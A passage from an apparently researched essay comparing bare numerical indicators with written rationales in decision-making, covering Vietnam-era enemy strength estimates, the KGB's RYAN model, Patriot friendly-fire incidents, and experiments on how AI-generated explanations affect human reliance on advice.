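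Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, challenged the count of living enemy troops more directly. In 1966 he read a captured document that put the guerrillas and militia in Binh Dinh province at about 50,000. The military command's figure was about 4,500. Adams went through documents from other provinces and came to believe that the enemy had nearly 600,000 people under arms or in support, about twice the official total. His method depended on the official estimate adding up named categories of troops for each province. If the command had written only that the enemy had "substantial irregular forces", the captured document would not have contradicted it.

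The command replied that much of the gap came from part-time village militia, who were often poorly armed and could not mount an offensive. That was a reasonable argument about whom to count, but the command was also concerned about publicity. In August 1967 a cable from its headquarters in Saigon warned that reporters would draw gloomy conclusions from a higher total. The CIA's negotiators gave way in September. The national estimate issued in November put enemy military forces at between 223,000 and 248,000 and described the militia in words, without adding them to the total.

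Leaving militiamen out of the estimate of enemy strength made it inconsistent with the body count, which included them. If three in ten of the reported dead were militia, 10,000 deaths removed only 7,000 men from the force in the estimate. Adams and others saw this at the time, and they could see it because both the body count and the estimate were numbers.

Adams lost the argument inside the government, although the CIA pressed for higher figures after Tet. His defeat shows that a sceptic can work from a stated rule, named inputs and simple arithmetic, find a large error, and still fail to change the number the president sees. It doesn't explain why Tet came as a surprise, since most of the attackers belonged to regular units that the estimate included.

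### The Soviet model of the risk of war

In the Soviet Union, hardly anyone could have done what Adams did. In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a computer model to warn of a surprise American nuclear attack. It became part of a larger effort known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The fullest American account is a 1990 report, since declassified, by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers to the White House.

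The model compared the combined military, economic and political power of the Soviet Union and the United States. It used about 40,000 weighted pieces of data, reportedly chosen from the kinds of factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet economy. American power was always set at 100, and Soviet power was scored relative to it. The model's experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and preferred 70, while 40 was the critical threshold. By 1984 the score was 45. The Politburo, the small group that ran the country, is said to have received monthly reports based on the model.

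Because the score was a ratio to American power, it could fall even if Soviet power did not change. A score of 60, for example, would drop to about 45 if American power grew by a third (60 / 1.33 ≈ 45). A member of the Politburo who saw only the new score could not tell which side had changed.

The bigger problem was the KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. The score measured relative strength, but this assumption led them to treat it as a measure of danger. The advisory board thought that the Soviet Union really was vulnerable. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their plans required. So someone who checked all 40,000 inputs might have found nothing seriously wrong with the score of 45. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed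 the mistake, which was to treat the score as evidence of what Washington intended.

According to the advisory board, many senior KGB specialists had serious reservations about some of the views of Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB and later Soviet leader, but they generally accepted the premise. Some officers in the field complained that rushed deadlines had led to badly designed instructions for collecting warning signs. A CIA monograph (1997) similarly concludes that the KGB abandoned proper professional methods in gathering these signs.

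A separate part of RYAN had officers abroad watch for signs such as unusual stocks in blood banks or changes at the places where leaders would shelter. Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, describes talks in August 1984, when the KGB's Lev Shapkin visited East Germany's foreign intelligence service, which Markus Wolf led. Officers in the field received only tasks derived from the list of indicators, not the list itself, so they could see little of the purpose. This kept the list secret and was meant to discourage stock answers, but an officer who counted lighted windows at a ministry couldn't say whether the count deserved any weight.

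Shapkin did want to improve the list by keeping only the signs that an attacker could not avoid giving. He warned against being misled by the sheer number of Western military measures. He also said that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might come without most of the expected signs. The note's demand for "clear-headedness" describes what the KGB required of the staff it was training, though Unredacted (2014), a blog of the National Security Archive, treats it as a sign of doubt about the whole programme. Wolf expressed his scepticism more clearly in his memoirs, which Unredacted quotes. He thought the exercises were a waste of time, but the orders were "no more open to discussion than other orders from above".

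It is unclear how much the model influenced the Politburo. The advisory board found no evidence that Soviet leaders had based contingency plans on its scores, and some American analysts have doubted that the leadership seriously feared an attack. The board guessed, plausibly, that the model influenced the leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers and a scientific-looking figure would have appealed to them.

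### A wrong label on a Patriot screen

During the invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. According to The Register (2004), the first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, and the second was Lt. Nathan White's Navy F/A-18, returning to its carrier on 2 April.

A Patriot crew sees little of the reasoning behind a warning. According to MIT Technology Review, the computers classify what the radar has found and display their conclusions as icons on a screen. In these incidents, the system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. An icon is an extreme case of a bare indicator because it shows a category without even a probability, and a crew that believes a missile is coming has very little time to question the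 icon.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system ran largely on automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That made sense for the threat Patriot's designers had in mind, a heavy missile attack. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so roughly three in ten missile icons would have stood for friendly aircraft. An operator could not learn that from the icon, or from years of exercises with many missiles and few friendly planes.

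Someone had noticed one of the main causes long before the war. Friendly aircraft are supposed to identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal, but the equipment for this performed very badly in Iraq. The Defense Science Board wrote that it had also performed badly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will to fix it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds, from an Army briefing, that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened the officers' skill at tracking aircraft.

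More reasons on the screen might have helped a little. A sentence such as "descending steeply, no reply to the identification signal" would have given a crew two claims to test. But to test them, the crew would have needed a link to another radar or to someone who knew the flight schedule, and the Defense Science Board noted that a battery could be "very much alone". In an account quoted in The Register, outside knowledge came from a technician at Raytheon, which makes Patriot, who burst through the door and shouted at the crew not to shoot. The board recommended more control for operators, with changes to software, displays and training. But control is of limited use to a lone crew with seconds to decide if they have nothing to check the icon against.

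### Exact targets and official authority

The cases compare as follows.

| Indicator | Rule and inputs | Could others repeat the arithmetic? | Record over time | Effect of the doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet grades | Written down and named | Yes, by hand until the revision | Monthly, blurred by changes of adviser | Designers revised the system |
| Body count | Simple rule, unverified reports | The sums, but not the counts | Long, with no independent check | Little during the war |
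| Enemy strength | Named categories, disputed definitions | Yes | Yes | Higher CIA figures only after Tet |
| RYAN score | Known to a few KGB specialists | Only inside the KGB | Monthly, with no attack to test it | Revised lists of signs, same premise |
| Patriot icon | In the software | Not in the time available | Exercises showed identification failing | No fix before the war |

On a favourable reading of this history, sceptics had something exact to attack when they were given numbers. Adams could check one figure against another. Pool and colleagues could measure how far an adviser's grade was from a villager's. The RYAN score and the Patriot icon, the two indicators whose workings were hardest to see, were also the hardest for their users to challenge. This supports showing the inputs and weights behind a figure.

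A less favourable reading is that people defer to numbers simply because they are numbers. Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to figures when outsiders don't trust their judgement, because a calculation looks impersonal. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed cost-benefit analysis largely to defend its dams and canals against critics in Congress and rival agencies. On Porter's account, numbers are persuasive because anyone could in principle check the rule behind them, so few people feel that they have to.

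That authority can push written reports aside. The 1967 estimate mentioned the militia in its prose but left them out of the total, which was the figure used in speeches and briefings. Ben Connable reached a similar view of more recent wars in a study for RAND, a research organisation. Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) summarises his argument that assessments of counterinsurgency campaigns had relied too much on aggregated figures. Connable preferred written assessments from each level of command, which keep the local circumstances that an average removes. If he is right, some of the bad news in these wars was in written reports that received less attention than the numbers.

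The favourable reading better explains how people found errors, but Porter's better explains what happened after they did. In Vietnam, somebody usually noticed. Officers doubted the body count, and an analyst re-estimated the enemy's strength from captured papers, but they lacked the rank to make their doubts matter and had no superiors who wanted to hear them. The history therefore only weakly supports the idea that bare indicators kept commanders sceptical. Nor can every failure be blamed on the format, since a general who wants good news can find it in a table or an essay.

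The American side of the RYAN story is a useful check because the CIA and its sister agencies assessed it in prose. In 1984 they issued two estimates, which concluded that Soviet leaders did not really expect an American attack. The advisory board disagreed with many of the conclusions and was more troubled by the reasoning. It found the estimates overconfident and wrote that their defenders had protected strongly worded interpretations by "explaining away facts" that did not fit. Both estimates had set out alternative scenarios, but this did little good. The chairman of the council responsible for the estimates thought that the failing "was not grave", and the board itself may have been too sure that the fear was real. Still, the estimates argued their case at length, with stated reasons and outside reviewers, and readers had as much trouble overturning them as Adams had with a total.

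As part of its remedy, the board wanted analysts working on questions as serious as nuclear war to set out a few full interpretations of the same evidence, each with a rough probability and an assessment of the harm that could result from wrongly rejecting it. A policymaker could then guard against an unlikely but disastrous possibility without first having to convince others that it was true.

None of these commanders and leaders saw only bare numbers, except perhaps the Patriot crews. Modern experiments on numerical and verbal probabilities can show people a figure with nobody there to argue for it, but in Saigon a briefing officer stood beside the chart. Pool and colleagues recommended graphs and larger map overlays to make the hamlet grades easier to use. The KGB's monthly scores reached the Politburo in reports, and when Moscow wanted Czechoslovakia's help with RYAN, the Czechoslovak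 interior minister gave his own Politburo an emotional speech about the coming attack. The older equivalent of a generated rationale was often a person arguing for the figure. A general could ask the briefing officer where the number came from and watch his face while he answered, which he couldn't do with a paragraph on a screen.

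## What experiments find when advice comes with reasons

In Saigon, nobody could tell how much of a general's confidence came from the figure and how much from the officer explaining it. An experimenter can separate the two by giving similar people the same advice and including reasons for only some of them. In most of the experiments that come close to this design, people accepted more wrong advice when it came with reasons. The results differ on whether people also became worse at telling right advice from wrong, and very few of the experiments compare prose with a number.

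### Screening entries for MIT Solve

The closest test so far took place in a real competition, MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, had 72 experts and 156 community screeners judge 48 entries against a standard list of criteria, some factual and some matters of judgement, and decide which should go forward. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI, a GPT-4 recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or a recommendation of that kind with written reasons. They made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each.

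Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had AI help, with or without reasons. The reasons made no significant difference on factual criteria. On matters of judgement, screeners followed GPT-4 12 points more often when it gave reasons, and this was equally true of experts and everyone else. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* presented this as good news, calling the version with reasons "particularly effective", but following GPT-4 more often is an advantage only if GPT-4 was right.

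Records of mouse clicks suggest that some screeners used GPT-4's reasons to challenge its recommendations. Lane and colleagues found that when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more on the recommendation overrode it more often, especially if it came with reasons. When the grounds were subjective, screeners who clicked more agreed more often. This fits the view that reasons help when they contain a fact to check. But screeners who already disagreed may have clicked more because they were looking for support for their own view.

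The researchers changed their interpretation after comparing the decisions with in-depth expert evaluations of the entries. Their 2025 paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that both groups with AI help made better decisions than the group without it. The written reasons increased compliance but didn't improve decisions further, and they may have led screeners to reject more unconventional entries with high potential. The "paradox" is that explanations meant to strengthen human oversight seem to have weakened it here.

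The newest version reaches a more negative conclusion about explanations, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*: "black-box recommendations improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". Screeners who read reasons became especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, including when the expert panel thought the entry should advance. The researchers say the reasons suppressed "productive overrides", where a person correctly refuses bad advice, because people read the text instead of checking for themselves.

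*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, by the software consultancy Okoone, reports that screeners who saw no AI advice agreed with GPT-4's verdict 54 percent of the time. Those who saw the advice agreed about 75 percent of the time, whether or not it came with reasons. If the advice put off nobody who would otherwise have agreed, it removed nearly half of the disagreements (21 of every 46). So most of the deference came from the bare recommendation, and adding reasons mainly affected which recommendations people followed.

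According to Okoone, the reasons led screeners to advance fewer weak entries but also to reject more good ones. This can leave the number of correct decisions unchanged. In an invented example, 40 of 100 entries deserve to advance. One group wrongly rejects 10 of those and wrongly advances 20 of the other 60, so it makes 70 correct decisions. A stricter group wrongly rejects 16 and wrongly advances 14, and also makes 70 correct decisions. For a competition looking for unusual ideas, losing six good entries is probably worse than reading six extra bad ones. For the same reason, a staff screening reports of a possible attack would have cause to worry about persuasive arguments for dismissing a report.

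The 2025 and 2026 accounts differ on whether the group with reasons did better than people with no AI. They conflict less than they seem to, because even if one group clearly beats the unaided screeners and another falls just short, the difference between those two groups can still be due to chance. Both versions support the safer conclusion that reasons increased compliance without improving decisions. That conclusion still depends on treating the experts' opinion as the right answer, since nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed. The experiment also used GPT-4, a 2023 model, so it doesn't show what better reasons from a better model would have done.

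### Adding reasons to a confidence score

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues showed their comparison group the AI's recommendation and its confidence, whereas the screeners in the MIT Solve experiment never saw a number. That group is the closest match in this literature to a commander looking at 0.78. Participants recruited online judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so there was room for each to correct the other.

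The explanations for the reviews were mostly highlighted words. Those for the law school questions were short arguments written by human experts, because language models in 2021 could not write good ones. On some of the tasks, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve results further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

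Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive design. When the AI was confident, it explained only its first choice, and when it was unsure, it explained its first two choices so that people would think harder. This didn't clearly beat the confidence score either. In the river case, the AI would give both a paragraph arguing for an attack and one arguing for an exercise only when its estimate was close to even. The design depends on the confidence score being low when the AI is wrong.

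*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment with text from a language model. In each of 15 cases, 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese teaching hospital chose among five drugs for a patient. GPT-4o had answered the same exam questions with 73.4 percent accuracy, compared with 61.7 percent for the students on a similar test. One group of students saw only a drug's name as advice. A second saw the top two drugs with probabilities, such as 70 percent and 30 percent. Two more groups each saw one of these kinds of advice with a paragraph of medical reasoning.

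The students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs before and after seeing the advice. The researchers paid them by a rule that rewards honest probabilities. Putting everything on the right drug earned 2 yuan, spreading the points evenly earned 1.20 yuan, and putting everything on a wrong drug earned nothing. Accuracy in this experiment means the share of points on the right drug, so a student can lose accuracy without changing the final choice.

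Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, so the overall gain is about 3.3 points (0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9). An undated draft of the study, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives a gain of 4.3 and a loss of 4.6. Those figures would produce an overall gain of 1.9 points, but the draft reports 3.2. The 2025 figures are consistent with each other and with the averages for the four groups, so they are better to use.

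On these numbers, explanations would do more harm than good if the model were right less than about 44 percent of the time. With a model as accurate as GPT-4o, they would do more harm than good if a point lost on wrong advice mattered more than about 3.5 times as much as a point gained on right advice. That ratio is easy to exceed when the advice concerns the reserve. The students' results are the best evidence here that the same explanation feature can be worth having for routine work but not for the decision a commander worries about most.

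Showing probabilities did not protect the students, though the researchers had expected a figure like "70 percent" to remind them that the model might be wrong. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered scores by 6.6 points if probabilities were shown and by 3.1 points if they weren't. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the explanation made students too sure of advice that the model had marked as uncertain. Another possibility is that the explanation was mostly about the first drug, so students who had been considering the second one dropped it.

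Some of the study's other evidence is weaker than the researchers suggest. They calculated how accurate a perfectly logical student would have had to think GPT-4o was to revise as the students did. With explanations, this implied accuracy was 88.2 percent when the advice was right and 79.2 percent when it was wrong, both above the true rate of about 73 percent. But explanations raised the implied accuracy by only about 4.3 points, so students also overrated advice without explanations.

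The researchers also found that explanations increased the size of students' revisions more when the advice was wrong, and they treat this as a loss of discernment. Part of the effect may only reflect how likely students first thought the recommended drug was to be correct. Suppose a logical student knows that the model is right 73 percent of the time. If the student first gives the recommended drug a 60 percent chance of being correct, that figure should rise to about 94 percent. If the student first gives it only 10 percent, it should rise to about 55 percent, which is a larger revision. Wrong advice conflicts with a good student's first opinion more often than correct advice does, so it leaves more room for a large revision.

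Explanations did the most harm to students who were skilled but unsure of themselves. With explanations, these students gained 3.6 points when the advice was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, which left them slightly worse off overall at GPT-4o's accuracy. Less skilled students who were confident in wrong answers gained the most. This was an exploratory analysis of small subgroups, so it needs repeating. Khanna and colleagues want systems to show explanations only when the model is confident or the user is inexperienced. They estimated the benefits of such a system but didn't test one. Showing explanations only when the advice was right would have gained students 4.6 points on average instead of 3.3, though no system could do this perfectly.

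### Neutral wording and persuasive wording

If persuasive explanations lead people to accept errors, a developer could fix the problem by asking the model for a plainer style. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a study led by a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory. Their 320 participants, recruited online, read a table of facts about a person. Half judged whether a student had passed a course, and half whether an adult earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o supplied a prediction and was right roughly 67 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the task and the prompt.

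One group saw only the prediction, such as "Pass". The others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length and difficulty, and each supported GPT-4o's actual prediction, unlike the deliberately deceptive explanations that Danry and colleagues used. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

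Before collecting data, the researchers expected more persuasive wording to make people follow the model more and decide less accurately. Neither expectation held up. Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the model more when they had explanations, but only the neutral style clearly raised reliance above the level seen with the model's prediction alone. Reliance tapered off with the extreme style, perhaps because participants noticed the overselling. On this evidence, asking for sober prose would not remove the effect, and might even make it harder for a staff to resist, since a sober paragraph looks like good staff work.

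In an unplanned further analysis, the extra reliance came largely from cases where GPT-4o was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at choosing when to follow it. Fewer people beat the model's accuracy in the two persuasive groups (18 and 19 out of 80) than with the prediction alone (24) or with the neutral style (25), but differences that small could be chance. Participants took longest to decide after reading the extreme explanations. The recorded times leave out most of the reading, because timing started only once the whole text had appeared.

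Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether explanations make people accept errors, because the model was usually right. If it is right 70 percent of the time and explanations make people follow it 5 points more often in every case, accuracy rises by only 2 points. With 80 people in each group, Marusich and colleagues could easily have missed a change that small. Their null result on accuracy is good evidence against a large benefit from narratives, but it isn't evidence that narratives were harmless.

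Doctors and laypeople split more sharply when they judged images of skin. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher named Xu says that a language model's explanations produced laypeople's largest gain in accuracy, about 13 percent, when the AI was right, and their largest loss, about 21 percent, when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Primary care physicians know a good deal about skin, so they could compare the explanation with what they already knew. This appears to be the *Nature Medicine* experiment that DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports.

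### Numerical workings and wrong reasons

Designers can show the weights behind a number instead of a written explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), with about 3,800 participants across several experiments. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that multiplied features such as floor area by fixed weights and added the results. Some saw the weights along with the predicted price, and others saw the same prediction without the weights.

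People who saw a short list of the model's weights were better at predicting its price for another apartment. In ordinary cases, they didn't follow the model's predictions noticeably more closely than people who hadn't seen the weights. But when the model gave a bad price for an unusual apartment, such as a small one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, they were less likely to correct it. The researchers think the extra figures drew attention away from the apartment. The disadvantage largely went away when a message pointed out what was unusual about it.

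This suggests that a weighted list isn't a safe alternative to a paragraph. An officer checking the multiplication in 0.30 × 0.90 may miss that the bridging trucks are empty. The apartment model also erred despite correct arithmetic, because its weights suited normal apartments but not the odd one. A list that marks conflicts with other reports, as the redesigned river display did, works more like the message about the odd apartment, because both show people where to look.

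A wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is correct. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues studied 160 people who worked with an AI that sometimes gave incorrect explanations for correct advice. The incorrect explanations made people and the AI perform worse together. People also picked up faulty reasoning from the explanations and kept using it when they later worked without the AI.

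Most measures of reliance would miss this harm, because they count a decision as correct even when someone accepts right advice for a bad reason. Suppose the aid correctly predicts an attack in March, but its explanation cites radio silence when the real sign was the fuel convoys. The staff moves the reserve, which turns out to be the right decision. In June, the same officers watch the radios and ignore the convoys. A bare 0.78 would have been better in this case, because it would not have given them a false sign to watch for. The experiment doesn't show how often language models give wrong reasons for right answers, and a staff that reviewed the March attack carefully might find the mistake.

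### What the averages hide

Reviews that pool many experiments give a milder picture. In a 2022 meta-analysis of explainable AI, Schemmer and colleagues found that people performed better with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. But adding explanations to the AI's predictions made no detectable difference to performance, so most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions themselves.

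Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved choosing between options. Including an explanation or a confidence level with the AI's advice made no detectable difference. Almost all the experiments in both reviews predate the kind of written rationale that AI now generates, and many used highlighted words or charts as explanations.

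These results contradict the claims that explanations generally improve decisions or generally ruin them. They show little about whether people catch errors, though, because a gain on right advice and a loss on wrong advice, like those of Khanna and colleagues' students, can cancel out in an average. Pooling also mixes tasks where people can check the explanation, like the largest of Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, with tasks where they can't, like the hardest biographies in the Munich study.

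Even when results are split by whether the AI was right, they disagree on whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers but raised acceptance of right ones more, so people accepted more errors while becoming slightly better at telling the two apart. Marusich and colleagues' unplanned analysis suggests that explanations instead cost people some of their ability to follow the model selectively.

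Experiments with judges in a real contest, medical students and people recruited online have all found that people accept wrong advice more often when it comes with reasons. There is less evidence that reasons also make people worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

### Do long runs of similar tasks explain it?

Defenders of explanations can object that people who judge one entry or patient after another in these experiments may tire, stop reading the reasons and agree out of habit, while a commander facing one grave decision would read every line. The objection is reasonable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed in 1993 that people who monitored an automated system while doing other tasks missed many of its failures, especially when it had been consistently reliable, a pattern psychologists call complacency.

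Participants in the newer experiments made few decisions, however. Screeners at MIT Solve made about 13 each, the medical students 15, and Marusich and colleagues' participants 20 after a little practice. The last group also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which regularly reminded them that the model made mistakes. Tiredness and habit should also affect people who get no explanations, since they face just as many cases. Complacency could therefore explain the results only if it grew faster when reasons were present. That could happen, because a page of text is more tiring to check than one word, but then the reasons would still be part of the cause.

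Researchers could test the objection by comparing early decisions with late ones. If explanations helped people catch errors in the first three cases and stopped helping by the fifteenth, the objection would be right. They could also give each person only one decision, but would then need many more participants. Pay matters too. Marusich and colleagues paid a flat $5, whereas Khanna and colleagues paid their students for accuracy and made larger donations to patients when the students did well. The students still lost accuracy when explanations came with wrong advice.

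In much military work, officers may be more likely to accept errors than the objection suggests. The AI in these experiments was wrong in about a quarter to a third of cases, which is often enough to keep people alert. An aid that a staff uses every day might be wrong one time in fifty, and an officer who goes weeks without seeing a mistake has more reason to become complacent than a medical student who spends an hour in a conference room. The objection is strongest for the rare decision that a commander has time to consider alone, and nobody has tested that case with generated rationales.

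### Prose against a number

The table sets out what each experiment compared. The effects are those of adding the reasons.

| Study | Shown without reasons | What the reasons added | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong | Prose against a number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane and colleagues | Pass or fail | Prose by GPT-4 | More correct rejections followed | More good entries rejected | No, there was no number |
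| Bansal and colleagues | Answer and confidence score | Highlighted words, or prose by people | Accepted more | Accepted more | Only for the law school questions |
| Khanna and colleagues, drug name | One drug | Prose by GPT-4o | Accuracy up 6 to 7 points | Accuracy down 3.1 points | No |
| Khanna and colleagues, probabilities | Two drugs with probabilities | Prose by GPT-4o | Accuracy up about 6 points | Accuracy down 6.6 points | Yes |
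| Marusich and colleagues | One-word label | Prose by GPT-4o | Followed somewhat more | Followed more | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Bare answer | Prose by GPT-4o | Accepted 11 points more | Accepted 4.6 points more | No |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Predicted price | Numerical weights | Little change | Errors corrected less | No, there was no prose |

The two gains for right advice in Khanna and colleagues' rows are estimates calculated from each group's overall accuracy and the losses on wrong advice.

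Only two of these experiments compare written reasons with a number, and in both, the readers who got reasons also saw the number. People wrote the reasons in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, so the one in which medical students saw probabilities is the only direct test of an AI-generated rationale against a bare number. GPT-4o generated that probability for its own answer, and it may be less reliable than a rate calculated from the model's past record. Steyvers and colleagues used a nine-word statement of confidence, which is similar to a bare number but is a sentence.

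The medical experiment also includes a comparison relevant to a staff that must choose between written explanations and a dashboard of numbers. Students who saw one drug with a written explanation averaged 72.1 percent accuracy, while students who saw two drugs with probabilities and no explanation averaged 67.7 percent. The model was right almost three times in four, and these overall averages can't show which group did better when its advice was wrong.

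## Do the findings hold for commanders and their staffs?

The medical students who chose drugs with GPT-4o's help answered exam questions alone. Most of the other experiments recruited people online for tasks they had never done. A commander has years of experience, a staff, doctrine (the armed forces' agreed methods for planning and reporting) and often very little time. Experience and a staff should make errors easier to catch than the experiments suggest, while time pressure should make them harder to catch. The evidence partly supports this, with important exceptions.

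### Knowing the subject and knowing the aid

Experts can catch an error when they know something that contradicts it. In the experiment with images of skin, when a language model explained its bad advice, laypeople became less accurate but physicians did not. At MIT Solve, however, experts followed GPT-4's reasons on matters of judgement as readily as the community screeners did. The results may differ because doctors see many rashes and later learn what they were, whereas it takes years to find out whether a new health venture was worth backing. If so, a brigade commander will be hard to mislead about how long a reserve needs to reach a river, but may be as easily misled as anyone else about what the enemy intends.

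Some evidence comes from inside the US intelligence agencies. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) reports two sets of experiments from a fellowship at the National Intelligence University. Experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI gave more explanation with its recommendations. They said the added explanation made them rely on the AI more, but it didn't.

This is encouraging, because people can make more correct decisions without changing how often they follow an aid, if they get better at telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and a group accepts 70. If 56 of those are right and 14 wrong, the group makes 62 correct decisions, counting the 6 wrong recommendations it rejects. If 62 are right and 8 wrong, it makes 74 correct decisions, counting the 12 it rejects. Hood's professionals may have improved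 for other reasons, such as paying more attention to the task. The fellowship also ended in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so they weren't reading the kind of argument a current model writes.

Professionals who considered themselves experts engaged reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. When people could choose how much explanation to see, they disliked the AI less and were more accurate, whichever level they chose. A staff could easily offer the same choice, although more than half of Chan's loan officers chose to see no explanation.

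In Hood's study, people who did not consider themselves experts accepted more recommendations when the AI presented them differently each time. A language model can also vary the wording and order of its answers, so a junior officer may never learn where to look for a missing item, whereas operators can with the fixed displays in the agent transparency studies. Hood's result doesn't show that varied prose also increases acceptance, but a staff could guard against that possibility by making the model fill in a fixed template.

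Officers also differ in how much they know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries do an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, and the experiment didn't test written reasons. Still, the pattern is a concern for a department that wants to give AI tools to its whole workforce, since many of its people have probably just gone from knowing nothing about language models to knowing a little.

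Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several sources told CNN younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. Younger analysts may be more used to chatbots, but they also have less experience of the subjects they write about, so the remark doesn't show which difference explains their trust.

Expertise can also fade with disuse. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites endoscopy research by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors who had repeatedly deferred to an AI became worse at diagnosis without it. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) quotes a similar worry from Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California. He thinks the models' orderly, step-by-step style may discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition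 that helps them spot rare exceptions. This is informed opinion rather than measurement, but if he is right, experience will protect future commanders less than it protects today's.

### "Likely" and 78 percent

Officers have strong habits about probability, and many prefer words to numbers. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that national security professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky action than those who read verbal ones, and more open to gathering further information. This contradicts a common argument for words, which is that a precise figure makes a guess look like knowledge and so encourages rash decisions.

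A possible reason is that a reader given 0.78 can see the remaining 0.22, while a reader who wants to act can treat "likely" as "yes". A staff finds out that the bridging trucks are empty by gathering more information. This result favours bare indicators, and the participants were much more like commanders than those in most other experiments.

This doesn't settle the dispute, though, because Friedman and colleagues compared two ways of stating a probability, not a bare number with a written argument, and a written argument can contain the figure 0.78. More caution also doesn't make commanders better at telling good plans from bad ones, since a commander who approves fewer risky plans will turn down some good ones too. And Khanna and colleagues found that when advice was wrong, a written explanation did medical students more harm if it came with probabilities than if it didn't. A number may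 make professionals cautious only until someone gives them a good argument for ignoring the uncertainty.

Friedman and colleagues also had people estimate probabilities themselves. Giving their estimates as numbers made people more overconfident, especially the poorer estimators. That is a problem for the redesigned river display, where officers enter a probability before they see the aid's. An officer who enters 0.9 on weak evidence may dismiss a well-founded 0.4 from the aid. The researchers thought that training might correct the bias, and a staff could start by scoring its officers' past estimates against what happened.

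### Thirty seconds to answer

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, tested how a time limit affects people who can consult a chatbot. Their three main experiments used seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale.

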